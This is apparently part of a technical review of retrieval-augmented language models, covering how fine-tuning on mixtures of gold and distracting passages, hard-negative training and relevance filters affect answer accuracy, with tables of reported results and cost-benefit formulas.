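The tuned model correctly identified random passages as useless, but abstained on questions it could have answered from memory. Random passages also moved the internal state furthest from its position with no passage, and larger shifts went with more abstentions. A different prompt might change the abstention rates considerably.

Yeh and Li also found that in later layers, the state with a relevant passage moved close to the state with no passage. They conclude that later layers favour the model's own knowledge and limit what a passage can contribute to hard questions. That conclusion seems too strong, because a relevant passage raised the tuned Gemma model's accuracy to 65.2% on trivia questions it had got wrong without passages. A small shift on the plot can therefore still mean a different answer.

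### Larger, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Nobody has shown that masking a few heads works in a large chat model. Kukreja and colleagues tested models with 32 to 72 billion parameters, but only by replacing the internal state with one from a clean run, and only on the first token of answers to mathematics problems. This raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 41% to 66%, above the 58% it achieved without the distracting text. Because the replacement state comes from a clean run, the result doesn't show whether a small set of heads caused the harm.

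Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version shared 13 of their top 20 intrusion heads. Masking ten heads changed the right answer's logit by less than 0.02 in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the large gains in accuracy on other tasks. The tuned model ran without the chat format it was trained on, so it could behave differently in an ordinary conversation.

Most of these experiments examine the last position of the prompt, where a model without reasoning begins its answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens first, and each one becomes part of the input for the next. It could strengthen the question's contribution by restating the question and writing that a passage is about the wrong year, but it could also copy a misleading name into its reasoning and make that name more likely later on. Liu and Chu turned reasoning off in the Qwen3 models they tested, and Huq's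 study includes only one reasoning model, which is too little evidence to settle which effect is stronger.

These experiments require access to a model's internal states, so outside researchers can't run them on closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. The heads identified so far may also behave differently after further training, since training on correct answers alone can teach a model to ignore useless passages.

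## Fine-tuning on mixed passages without relevance labels

Fine-tuning on questions, passages and correct answers can teach a model to ignore useless passages, even though the training data doesn't label which ones are useless. Some training examples contain gold passages and others contain distracting ones, and the target in both cases is the correct answer.

### Why correct answers can be enough

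The model's loss on one training example is $-\log p_\theta(a \mid q, c)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $a$ is the answer in the data. The loss is small when the model gives that answer a high probability. Let $P$ be the true distribution of answers in the training data. The average loss is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(a \mid q,c)\big] = H(a \mid q,c) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid q,c)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid q,c)\big)\big]$$

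The entropy $H$ is the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the question and context. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is zero when they match. The entropy doesn't depend on the weights, so the loss is lowest when $p_\theta(a \mid q,c) = P(a \mid q,c)$.

When $c$ is a gold passage, $P(a \mid q,c)$ puts nearly all the probability on the correct answer. If $c$ contains no information about the answer, $P(a \mid q,c) = P(a \mid q)$, and the model does best by answering as if the passage weren't there. These two cases correspond to the two lines of Shen and colleagues' formula for a retrieval-robust model, even though the loss contains no relevance label.

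The correspondence is not exact, because their formula falls back on the model's own probabilities, $p(a \mid q)$, while training pushes the model towards $P(a \mid q)$. If a question has one right answer, $P(a \mid q)$ is 1 for that answer, even if $p(a \mid q)$ is low. Training can therefore push a model to memorise new facts as well as to ignore passages.

Developers choose distracting passages for a training set that lack the answer, so a model that recognises one can rule out every name in it. This helps in a test built the same way, but probably less in a real search, where a passage about something else may mention the right answer in passing.

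### When the model cannot tell the passages apart

The argument assumes that the model can detect some difference between gold and distracting passages. Suppose the only clue is whether the passage states the relationship that the question asks about, and that 80% of gold passages and 20% of distracting ones do so. If $d$ is the distraction ratio, the share of training examples with distracting context, then a passage with the clue is gold with probability

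$$\frac{0.8(1-d)}{0.8(1-d) + 0.2d}$$

The table gives this probability and the one for passages without the clue. The model with the lowest loss would rely on each kind of passage to the degree given by its probability.

| Distraction ratio | Passage with the clue | Passage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 94% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

When all the training passages are relevant, relying on every passage gives the lowest loss, so training doesn't teach the model to use the clue. When half are irrelevant, the model gives little weight to most passages that lack the clue, but it also gives less weight to the good ones. In principle, the best ratio is therefore close to the share of searches that fail in actual use.

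Real models usually have better signals than this, since probes can often detect from their internal states whether a context is sufficient. Fine-tuning can teach a model to act on information it already has.

### Training on answers the model does not know

When a training example contains a gold passage, the model can lower its loss by reading the answer there. When the passage is distracting and the model doesn't know the answer, it can lower its loss only by memorising the fact or guessing.

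Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured how memorising new facts affects what a model already knows. They used simple questions about Wikipedia facts, without passages. A fact counted as known if the model answered correctly under all of several prompts, and unknown if it answered correctly under none. They trained models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known beforehand. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

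| Weights trained | Training facts | Unknown facts learned | Other known facts still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Known and unknown | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward blocks | Known and unknown | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention heads | Known and unknown | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All | Known only | None included | 95.8% |

In the first one or two passes through the data, the model mostly learned the question format, and its accuracy on the other known facts peaked at 93%. It then began to memorise the unknown facts, and its accuracy fell by about 15 points. Training on known facts alone caused no such drop, so the unknown facts were responsible rather than fine-tuning itself.

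Training only the attention heads prevented most of the damage because the model learned almost none of the new facts. This suits retrieval training, which aims to change how the model treats passages.

Kaplan and colleagues also tried self-distillation, which keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself. They trained on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and then continued on all the facts with a penalty for drifting from the copy's output probabilities. The loss on one example was then roughly

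$$-\log p_\theta(a \mid q) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{copy}}\,\|\,p_\theta\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Self-distillation reduced the drop in accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to about 2, while the model learned nearly as many new ones. LoRA did not do the same. It left accuracy on the other known facts between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

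New facts about invented names that resembled real ones damaged existing knowledge, and the damage grew with the number of facts. Facts about random identifiers caused almost no damage, even with a million of them. Company and product names are closer to the invented names than to random identifiers.

These experiments contained no passages, so applying their results to retrieval training is an inference. Retrieval training runs are also short, which may limit the harm. But *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly reduced its accuracy on individuals it already knew, while the new facts took longer to learn. A short run could therefore do some damage to existing knowledge before it teaches the model anything new.

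A model may also learn to answer unfamiliar questions confidently. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier findings that models hallucinate more as the share of new facts in training rises, and that they answer unfamiliar questions the way such questions were answered in their training data. If every unfamiliar question in training is confidently answered with a name, the model will tend to answer other unfamiliar questions the same way.

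Yoran and colleagues tried to avoid this by leaving out single-fact questions that GPT-3 answered wrongly. But they were training Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model that could probably answer fewer questions correctly. It would be safer to test the questions on the model being trained, and to filter only the examples with distracting passages.

### Three distraction ratios

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned their five open models separately on each of their five question sets. Each run followed the same steps:

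1. Take about 3,000 training questions, with the same prompt as in the test.
2. Give 0%, 20% or 50% of them distracting passages from the top ten search results, and the rest gold passages.
3. Train for one pass in batches of 64, which is about 47 updates, with either full fine-tuning or LoRA.
4. Repeat with learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.005 and keep the run with the best score.

The paper doesn't describe a separate validation set for the last step. If the best run was chosen by its score on the 200 test questions, the reported scores are somewhat too high, because the best of about a dozen runs probably owes part of its score to luck. The large differences between ratios are probably too big for this to explain, but differences of two or three points mean little.

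The table shows results for Vicuna-13B on AmbigQA with full fine-tuning. N is 45.15 throughout and comes from a copy of the model fine-tuned without any passages.

| Distraction ratio | G | D | Break-even retriever accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.95 | 18.98 | 0.48 |
| 20% | 74.36 | 31.60 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 74.33 | 44.10 | 0.03 |

Training on gold passages alone made the model much easier to mislead than it was before training, when its D was 30. The prompt still included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge when the context was unhelpful, but 3,000 examples in which the context always helped outweighed it. When half the training examples had distracting passages, D came within about a point of N and G did not fall. The retriever then had to succeed on only 3% of the questions for retrieval to help, compared with 48% after gold-only training.

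Vicuna-13B is one of the better cases. On the same questions, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B were still about 7 points below N at a ratio of 50%. The next table shows averages over the five models, again with full fine-tuning.

| Set | N | D at 0% | D at 20% | D at 50% | G at 0% | G at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 45.6 | 15.2 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| ePQA | 53.2 | 42.2 | 49.5 | 52.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 |
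| SciQ | 59.3 | 30.5 | 53.3 | 55.0 | 81.2 | 81.3 |
| MuSiQue | 19.0 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 48.0 | 50.7 |
| TopiOCQA | 45.0 | 22.8 | 35.8 | 38.0 | 68.7 | 67.8 |

Most of the improvement came from raising the share of distracting examples from 0% to 20%. On AmbigQA, this increased D by 23 points, and going to 50% added only about 3 more. A developer worried about losing accuracy on good passages could therefore start with a small share, although these results show almost no such loss even at 50%.

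Shen and colleagues also report that distracting examples sometimes improved the use of gold passages, especially on MuSiQue. The evidence is weak because the improvement in the average comes from one poor run, Llama-2-7B's after gold-only training. Its score with gold passages rose from 32.7 after that training to 51.4 at a ratio of 50%, while the average for the other four models fell from 51.8 to 50.5.

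### Questions with several facts, and conversations

The mixture worked less well on the multi-fact questions of MuSiQue and the conversations of TopiOCQA. At a ratio of 50%, D was still 6.5 points (about a third) below N on MuSiQue and 6.9 points (about 15%) below N on TopiOCQA. On AmbigQA and SciQ, D was still 7–9% below N.

Shen and colleagues suggest that the models need more data to learn to handle long inputs, since MuSiQue supplies several passages and TopiOCQA a whole conversation. They did not vary the amount of data, so this is a guess. Another explanation is that some questions require two facts, and a passage containing only one of them is useful but not sufficient. A model that has learned to sort contexts into helpful and unhelpful ones has no good response to such a passage.

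In practice, the shortfall matters more on TopiOCQA than on MuSiQue, where the models could answer few questions without search and so had little to fall back on. A conversational system with the TopiOCQA shortfall would lose about one in seven of the points that its model could have earned without search.

### Whether LoRA protects the model's own knowledge

Shen and colleagues conclude that after gold-only training, LoRA preserves Capability II better than full fine-tuning, because it adjusts fewer parameters. The AmbigQA scores with distracting passages don't support this conclusion well.

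| Model | Before training | Full, gold only | LoRA, gold only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 22.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 30.0 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | 53.3 | 20.2 | 53.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 33.5 | 11.0 | 8.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 41.2 | 15.9 | 40.5 |

LoRA looks better than full fine-tuning only for Vicuna-33B and Llama-2-13B, whose scores barely changed with training, possibly because the selected learning rates were too low. For the other three models, LoRA did about as badly as full fine-tuning or worse. On SciQ, LoRA preserved more of the original score than full fine-tuning did for the three Vicuna models, and less for the two Llama models.

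The two methods gave similar results when the training data included distracting passages. LoRA is still the sensible default because it needs fewer computing resources, but it doesn't remove the need for distracting examples.

### The first mixed training sets

Yoran and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small mixed training set could be enough for retrieval robustness. They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on 1,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Each question came with the top Google result, a low-ranked result or a random passage, with equal probability. Training took less than four hours on a single GPU.

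The table gives exact-match scores on Natural Questions for this model and two others trained for comparison. The model trained and tested without passages scored 34.1.

| Passage in the test | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Low-ranked result | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| Random passage | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |

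After mixed training, a random passage did almost no harm, and the model kept nearly all of the gain from good search results. Across three question sets, mixed training beat training on top results by 3.2 points when the test passages were random, but by only 0.2 when they were top results. The top search result sometimes lacks the answer, so a training set of top results already contains some distracting passages.

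With the top retrieved results, the fine-tuned 13B model also beat the prompted 70B version of Llama 2 by at least 3.3 points, although the larger model has over five times as many parameters and was more accurate without retrieval.

The benefits were less clear on new kinds of question. Yoran and colleagues trained a model on two sets of multi-fact questions and tested it on a third, Bamboogle. With random passages, the model scored 43.6 after mixed training and 29.8 after training without passages. But without retrieval, the model scored 47.4 before fine-tuning and 40.8 after fine-tuning without passages. Fine-tuning may have reduced the model's ability to answer unaided, although the test has only 120 questions and included a worked example that may have affected the results.

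Later work calls this method RetRobust. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) distinguishes it from fine-tuning on written explanations of how the answer follows from noisy passages.

### Training on harder passages

Later training sets include passages that are harder than random ones. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses four kinds of example: the question alone, with a helpful hint, with distracting text, and with both. The distracting text ranges from random documents to passages written to mislead.

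Amiraz and colleagues used their measure of the distracting effect to choose the hardest passages they could find. They built three training sets from the same 800 Natural Questions, each with five passages per question:

- **Ordinary:** the top five search results.
- **Reranked:** the top five results after a reranker had reordered them.
- **Hard:** in half the examples, one relevant passage and the four most distracting ones from all their methods, and in the other half, the five most distracting passages and no relevant one.

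They fine-tuned two Llama models with LoRA for three passes over the training data. The test set had equal shares of contexts built in the same three ways. The table shows the percentage of Natural Questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly.

| Training set | No relevant passage | Relevant passage present | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 | 56.7 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary | 21.0 | 62.4 | 46.9 |
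| Reranked | 19.9 | 63.2 | 47.0 |
| Hard | 32.0 | 59.8 | 49.4 |

Hard training helped most when no relevant passage was present, raising accuracy from 12.8% to 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after ordinary training. It lowered accuracy by about 3 points when a relevant passage was present. The same pattern appeared on three other question sets that the model had not trained on. On TriviaQA, accuracy without a relevant passage rose from 39.8% to 68.9%.

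Part of the rise from 12.8% may have little to do with distraction. The prompt's instruction was to answer "based on the passages below", with no mention of the model's own knowledge. Training taught the model to answer from that knowledge when the passages didn't help, which a better prompt could also have done.

The ordinary and hard training sets also differ in their distraction ratio, the share of examples with no relevant passage. Half of the hard examples had no relevant passage. The scores imply that about a fifth of the ordinary test contexts for Natural Questions lacked one, and the ordinary training set was probably similar. Shen and colleagues found that raising the distraction ratio improves D even when the passages are no harder, so the higher ratio probably explains some of the gain from hard training. A fair test would compare ordinary and hard passages at the same ratio.

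Someone who runs an ordinary search system should look at the results for each kind of test context. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, they were:

| Test contexts | Untrained | Ordinary training | Reranked training | Hard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 48.2 | 54.9 | 53.6 | 51.8 |
| Reranked results | 50.7 | 54.4 | 55.9 | 50.8 |
| Hard passages | 31.0 | 39.1 | 39.1 | 47.6 |

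The overall advantage of hard training comes entirely from the hard contexts. With ordinary search results, it did 3.1 points worse than ordinary training. It gained 6.7 points on questions with no relevant passage (16.7% against 10.0%) but lost 5.8 on those with one (61.1% against 66.9%). If those figures held for any mixture of questions, hard training would come out ahead only when the search failed on more than

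$$\frac{5.8}{5.8 + 6.7} \approx 46\%$$

of questions. It suits collections with poor coverage, or uses where a confident error from a bad passage costs much more than a missed answer. Otherwise, training on the system's own search results is simpler and slightly more accurate.

### Whether stronger models still need it

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Robust RAG* that the choice of training passages matters less as models improve. They fine-tuned models on four question sets and tested them with the top five results from Contriever. The table gives exact-match scores averaged over the four sets.

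| Training passages | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| Gold, dropping questions without one | 35.6 | 41.4 |
| Gold, or the top result if there is none | 39.3 | 46.0 |
| Top result | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| RetRobust mixture | 40.7 | 47.8 |
| Random result from the question's own search | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| Result from another question's search | 39.8 | 45.9 |

Llama-2-7B's jump from 2.2 mostly reflects formatting, since fine-tuning teaches a model to write the short answers that score well on exact match. The differences among the fine-tuned versions are more informative.

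Their main comparison covers four training strategies on TriviaQA: gold or top result, top result, the RetRobust mixture and random results. The relative gap between the best and worst shrank from 14.65% for Llama-2-7B to 4.36% for Llama-3-8B, or from 7.4 points to 2.5. But across all eight training methods run on both models, the relative gap on TriviaQA fell only from 14.65% to 11.74%, because a few methods still did badly with the newer model.

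They also tested methods that change the loss. One of these treats each kind of retrieval result as a separate environment and penalises uneven performance:

$$\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m) + \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e$$

Here $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Compared with training on the top result, this more complicated method raised the average score of the older model, Llama-2-7B, from 41.7 to 46.7 but lowered that of the newer Llama-3-8B from 49.2 to 46.9. This is the clearest evidence for their claim.

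The "random" passages come from the question's own search results, so they include gold passages and close misses in roughly the proportions a real search returns. The finding that they work well therefore supports training on realistic search results, but not on arbitrary text. With Llama-3-8B, training on truly irrelevant passages, taken from another question's search, did about 2.4 points worse.

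Ding and colleagues also tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They report that training on gold passages works better for models of up to 3 billion parameters, while training on random passages works better for larger models. The smallest model scored 19.3 on Natural Questions after training on gold passages and 16.3 after training on random ones. Llama-3-70B was an exception to the trend, scoring 44.8 with gold passages and 43.7 with random ones. For that model, training on the top result worked about as well as any other method.

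### How far the two studies conflict

The apparent conflict between the results of Ding and colleagues and those of Amiraz and colleagues comes mostly from differences in their tests. Ding and colleagues averaged over ordinary search results, many of which contain the answer. Amiraz and colleagues also found small differences between training sets on such contexts: 54.9%, 53.6% and 51.8% for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions. They found the large benefit of training on hard passages when testing on hard passages and on questions without a relevant passage, which Ding and colleagues did not report separately.

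Both studies also found that overall gains shrink as models get stronger. On TriviaQA, hard training beat the best alternative by 6.7 points for Llama-3.2-3B and by 2.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

The papers may actually disagree about how well models fall back on their own knowledge. When no relevant passage was present, hard training raised accuracy on Natural Questions by 11 points over ordinary training for Llama-3.1-8B, but by only 8 for Llama-3.2-3B. If stronger models no longer needed such training, the larger model should have gained less. It may have gained more because it had more knowledge to recover. An average over all search results doesn't show this difference, so the evidence that training choices stop mattering applies to average accuracy with a decent search, not to Capability II.

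Neither study covers the strongest current models, whose performance already drops little when passages are about the wrong subject. It is unclear whether their developers' training has had the same effect as this fine-tuning. A builder can check cheaply by measuring N and D before paying for fine-tuning.

### Training search agents

A search agent decides what to search for, reads the results and searches again before it answers. In *RAGShaper*, Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such agents on examples with planted distractions.

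One AI agent explored Wikipedia from a starting subject, collecting facts and writing misleading documents. These came in four kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | The 2025 financial report when the question is about 2024 |
| False shortcut | A document that links two facts directly and skips the step between them |
| Fragmented answer | Several documents that each cover one year of a company's profits |
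| Opinion | "Despite claims, I feel Drug X is useless" |

A language model then wrote questions that needed the collected facts. A teacher model, gpt-oss-120b, answered them by searching. Its first search always returned two misleading documents among the results, and later searches did so about half the time, though never twice in a row. The teacher was not told about the misleading documents. Tao and colleagues kept only the runs with correct answers and trained Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model, to reproduce the teacher's reasoning and searches.

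An agent trained on 4,500 synthetic examples that included misleading documents averaged 48.8 in exact match on four question sets, compared with 33.8 for an otherwise similar agent trained without those documents. The gap in F1 was smaller (59.8 against 51.6), so part of the exact-match difference is probably due to phrasing. Training on existing human-written questions gave an exact match of 42.3, so the synthetic examples were better than the human-written ones only when they included misleading documents.

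The training targets include the teacher's written reasoning as well as final answers. The teacher often explicitly rejects misleading documents in this reasoning, so the agent learns from examples of relevance judgement even though nobody labelled the documents by hand.

It also teaches a different response to poor search results. In 66.9% of the training runs, the teacher found the right answer by searching despite distractions. It answered correctly after failing to find useful information in only 4.2% of runs, and it never answered without searching. An agent trained this way learns to keep searching when the results are poor, but it gets little practice answering from its own knowledge when the collection doesn't contain the answer.

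## Deciding whether to add a relevance check

A model fine-tuned on a mixture of gold and distracting passages can answer almost as well with distracting passages as with none, without extra processing per question. A relevance check adds processing to every question and sometimes discards a good passage. It is worth adding for accuracy only if it prevents more errors than it causes, and some models make few errors that it could prevent.

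### How the explicit methods work

The filter that Yoran and colleagues built checks the answer against the passage, so it can run only after the model has answered:

1. The language model answers the question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without it.
2. An entailment model with 407 million parameters reads the passage and estimates the probability that it implies the answer given with it.
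3. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the answer given without the passage.

In the *General Hospital* example, a passage about an actor known for playing Cooper does not imply that he plays Jason, so the system should return the answer the model gives without retrieval, Steve Burton. For questions that need several facts, the filter also checks every intermediate answer and discards all the passages if any check fails.

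Yoran and colleagues examined cases in which a passage had led to a correct answer but the entailment model gave it a low score. In about half of them, the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the answer was right even though the passage did not directly imply it, partly because models can combine a passage with what they already know. A better entailment model would still give those cases low scores.

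In *Chain-of-Note*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) have the model write a short note on each passage before it answers. If a passage contains the answer, the model uses it. If a passage only gives useful background, the model combines it with its own knowledge. If every passage is irrelevant, the model answers from memory or writes "unknown". The passages stay in the input, so a mistaken note does not remove a good passage.

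*Self-RAG* (2023) trains one model to write labels along with its text. The labels indicate whether to search, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports what the model just wrote, and whether the response is useful. According to *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026), a separate critic model adds the labels to more than 150,000 training examples in advance, so the system runs without the critic. When it runs, the system processes up to ten passages in parallel and uses the labels to choose among possible continuations.

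*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Corrective RAG as a system that grades each document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect. If no document is correct, the system searches the web. If some are, it removes their irrelevant sentences and answers from the remaining text.

| Method | What makes the judgement | What happens to a rejected passage |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment filter | A small separate model, after a draft answer | The system answers without it |
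| Chain-of-Note | The answering model, in written notes | It stays in the input |
| Self-RAG | The answering model, in trained labels | Continuations based on it score lower |
| Selection prompt | The answering model, in an earlier call | The second call leaves it out |
| Corrective RAG | A separate grader | A web search replaces it if no document is good |

The last column matters most in practice. If a filter deletes a gold passage, the model cannot undo the error. Shen and colleagues warn about this error propagation, but their objection is much weaker against written notes.

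### When a filter pays

The scores with no context, gold passages and distracting passages ($N$, $G$ and $D$) show whether a filter would help. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the retriever finds a gold passage, $t$ the share of gold passages that the filter keeps, and $f$ the share of distracting passages that it wrongly keeps. When the filter rejects a passage, the model answers unaided and scores $N$. The average score with the filter is then

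$$r\,[tG + (1-t)N] + (1-r)\,[fD + (1-f)N]$$

Without it, the average is $rG + (1-r)D$. Subtracting gives the filter's gain:

$$\text{gain} = (1-r)(1-f)(N-D) - r(1-t)(G-N)$$

The first term is the gain from removing distracting passages, and the second is the loss from removing gold ones. The table applies the formula to scores from Shen and colleagues, assuming that the retriever succeeds on 70% of questions and the filter keeps 90% of gold passages and 20% of distracting ones. These three rates are invented for illustration. A perfect filter would keep every gold passage and remove every distracting one.

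| Model and questions | G − N | N − D | Gain from this filter | Gain from a perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted, AmbigQA | 18.9 | 18.6 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| GPT-4, prompted, MuSiQue | 51.9 | 5.5 | −2.3 | +1.7 |
| Vicuna-13B, tuned on gold passages only, AmbigQA | 27.8 | 26.2 | +4.3 | +7.9 |
| Vicuna-13B, tuned on half distracting passages, AmbigQA | 29.2 | 1.1 | −1.8 | +0.3 |

The same filter raises Vicuna-13B's score by 4.3 points after gold-only training but lowers it by 1.8 points after mixed training. Mixed training already provides nearly all the benefit of a filter, so even a perfect one could add only 0.3 points. This upper limit, $(1-r)(N-D)$, is the quickest figure to calculate, and if it is close to zero, a builder doesn't need a filter for accuracy.

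The formula also gives the share of gold passages a filter can discard before it does more harm than good. With the other rates unchanged, that share is a third for GPT-4 on AmbigQA but only about 1% for the Vicuna model with mixed training.

A better retriever makes a filter less useful. GPT-4's filter on AmbigQA stops helping once the retriever succeeds on more than about 89% of questions.

Several assumptions make these numbers rough:

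- **One kind of passage per question.** The formula treats every context as all gold or all distracting. A filter that removes single passages can also help when a distracting passage sits beside a gold one, a situation in which Amiraz and colleagues measured losses of 6 to 11 points.
- **A good unaided answer.** The $N$ for the fine-tuned Vicuna models comes from a separate copy trained without passages. A real system would have to run that copy too, or accept whatever the model trained with passages scores unaided.
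- **Evenly spread errors.** A filter probably lets through the passages that look most like answers, and those tend to mislead the model most. If the 20% that slip through did twice the average damage, GPT-4's gain would fall from 3.1 points to 2.0.
- **Enough questions.** The filter would break even for the Vicuna model with mixed training if its true loss to distracting passages were about 8.5 points instead of 1.1, which is unlikely but not impossible with 200 questions per score.

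Assuming that a filter keeps 90% of gold passages and 20% of distracting ones may also be optimistic. Chen and colleagues found that Phi-4 refused 18.3% of sufficient cases and answered 40.0% of insufficient ones. A filter with those error rates would improve GPT-4's score by only 0.9 points.

### Searching again or abstaining after a rejection

A rejected passage need not lead to an unaided answer. If the system searches again and averages a score of $W$ on those questions, $W$ replaces $N$ in the formula:

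$$\text{gain} = (1-r)(1-f)(W-D) - r(1-t)(G-W)$$

If the second search finds a gold passage half the time, $W$ is about 59 for the Vicuna model with mixed training, and the filter that lowered its score by 1.8 points now raises it by 2.6. If the second search succeeds only a quarter of the time, which is plausible because the first search already failed on most of these questions, the gain is about 0.2. A check can therefore be worth adding to trigger a better search even when the model ignores bad passages well, especially for private documents, where the model's unaided answers are mostly guesses.

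If the system abstains after a rejection, the calculation has to include the cost of wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a refusal 0, and a wrong answer lose $m$ points, and treat $G$ and $D$ as shares of right answers. Compared with a system that always answers, the gain is

$$(1-r)(1-f)\,[m(1-D) - D] - r(1-t)\,[G - m(1-G)]$$

With GPT-4's AmbigQA scores and the same invented rates, the filter is worth adding once the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times the benefit of a right one. A medical system would easily pass that threshold, but a trivia assistant probably would not.

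### Tuning with and without written relevance reasoning

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, compared fine-tuning with and without an explicit relevance check. They trained Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro on a mix of 50,000 search questions, conversations, fact checks and multiple-choice questions, each with up to 40 retrieved passages. The implicit version trained the models to give only the answer, while the explicit version trained them to first write a paragraph identifying the useful passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training paragraphs, given the correct answer, and was told to explain the answer from its own knowledge if no passage supported it.

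On the new question sets, the version with written reasoning did better than the implicit one, which did better than the untuned chat models. When asked which English chemist discovered the most elements, untuned Gemma answered William Hyde Wollaston and the implicit version answered William Ramsay. The reasoning version picked out a passage crediting Humphry Davy with nine elements and answered correctly.

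This is the best direct evidence for the explicit approach, but it doesn't isolate the value of judging relevance. The explicit model could write up to 256 tokens and the implicit model only 32, so part of the gain may come from having room to reason. A longer output is also more likely to contain the reference answer, which helps if answers are scored by string matching. Jin and colleagues report the results as curves for 1,000 questions per set, without separating questions whose passages lacked the answer, so the results don't show whether the model got better at using good passages or at ignoring bad ones.

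Yu and colleagues varied the share of irrelevant passages. They had GPT-4 write notes for 10,000 questions and trained Llama-2-7B on the notes. The table gives exact-match scores averaged over three question sets, with five passages per question.

| Irrelevant passages | Trained without notes | Trained with notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 67.7 |
| 20% | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| 80% | 54.5 | 57.7 |
| All | 39.7 | 47.7 |

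The notes added two to three points when at least one passage was relevant and eight points when none was. Yu and colleagues do not give the model's unaided score on these questions, so it is unclear how much of its own knowledge the model recovered by using the notes. With ordinary search results, the gain on the three sets was only 1.4 to 2.8 points.

GPT-4 was also tested with three prompts, without further training. With ordinary search results, it averaged 63.1% when it answered directly, 64.4% when it reasoned step by step, and 65.7% when it wrote notes. Step-by-step reasoning therefore gave half of the gain from notes, although differences this small could be chance. On TriviaQA, where retrieval had lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 74.2% to 70.6%, step-by-step reasoning barely helped, while notes raised accuracy to 74.6%.

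Writing notes increased the fine-tuned model's time per question from 0.6 to 12.0 seconds. To avoid this delay, Yu and colleagues trained another copy half on examples with notes and half on examples without, then ran it without notes. It was as fast as the ordinary model and consistently more robust, and only slightly less robust than the model that wrote notes. Training on written judgements can therefore help even a system that never produces them.

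### Why selecting passages first did not help

Cao and colleagues tried a selection prompt modelled on an earlier method that had helped with artificial irrelevant text, but it did not improve robustness. They suggest that real search results contain passages that are harder to recognise as irrelevant.

These results fit with those of Jin and Yu. Models trained to write relevance judgements with the passages still in view improved, but an untrained model that had to commit to a selection did not. The entailment filter also discards passages. Yoran and colleagues compared a prompted model using that filter with a model fine-tuned on mixed passages that answered directly, and the fine-tuned model did better on all three question sets. That comparison gives fine-tuning an advantage, though, because the model with the filter had no training for the task.

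The evidence therefore supports training a model to reason about passages more than it supports putting a general-purpose filter in front of a capable model. None of these studies compared a trained filter with a trained implicit model using the same training data and output length.

### A small classifier that rejects whole sets of passages

*Sieve and Sage* does use a trained filter, but in a system designed to abstain when the evidence is contradictory or insufficient. A small text classifier, Longformer, reads the question and all the retrieved passages. It is trained to distinguish sets that support the answer from sets that also contain a contradicting passage. If it detects a contradiction, the system abstains without calling the large model. Otherwise, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for this task either answers or abstains for lack of evidence.

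The main comparison is with DTA-chatQA, a single model trained to abstain when neither its knowledge nor the passages suffice. On 491 medical questions, wrong answers fell from 319 to 140, while right answers fell from about 54 to 46 of the 116 answerable questions. The average time also fell, from 502 to 323 milliseconds, because the classifier needs much less compute and often makes the large model unnecessary. A filter can therefore save time when it leads to a refusal, contrary to the usual objection that checks add latency.

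Part of the improvement may come from the two-stage system's use of a large model specialised in medicine for these questions, and from the high share of simulated contradictions in the test. These made up about 44% of the test, far more than most real collections would produce.

A contradicted set still contains a correct passage, so abstaining discards an answer the system had found. The system can recover some of these answers by removing each of the five passages in turn and running the classifier on the remaining four. This reached 86.7% accuracy on 113 flagged search questions and 94.3% on 71 flagged news questions. Those figures are surprisingly high, because removing either of two conflicting passages restores agreement, so agreement alone can't show which was false. Other passages may have supported the true answer, or the classifier may have detected traces of how the false passages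 were made. Someone adopting the method should test it on naturally occurring contradictions, such as an old and a new version of the same policy.

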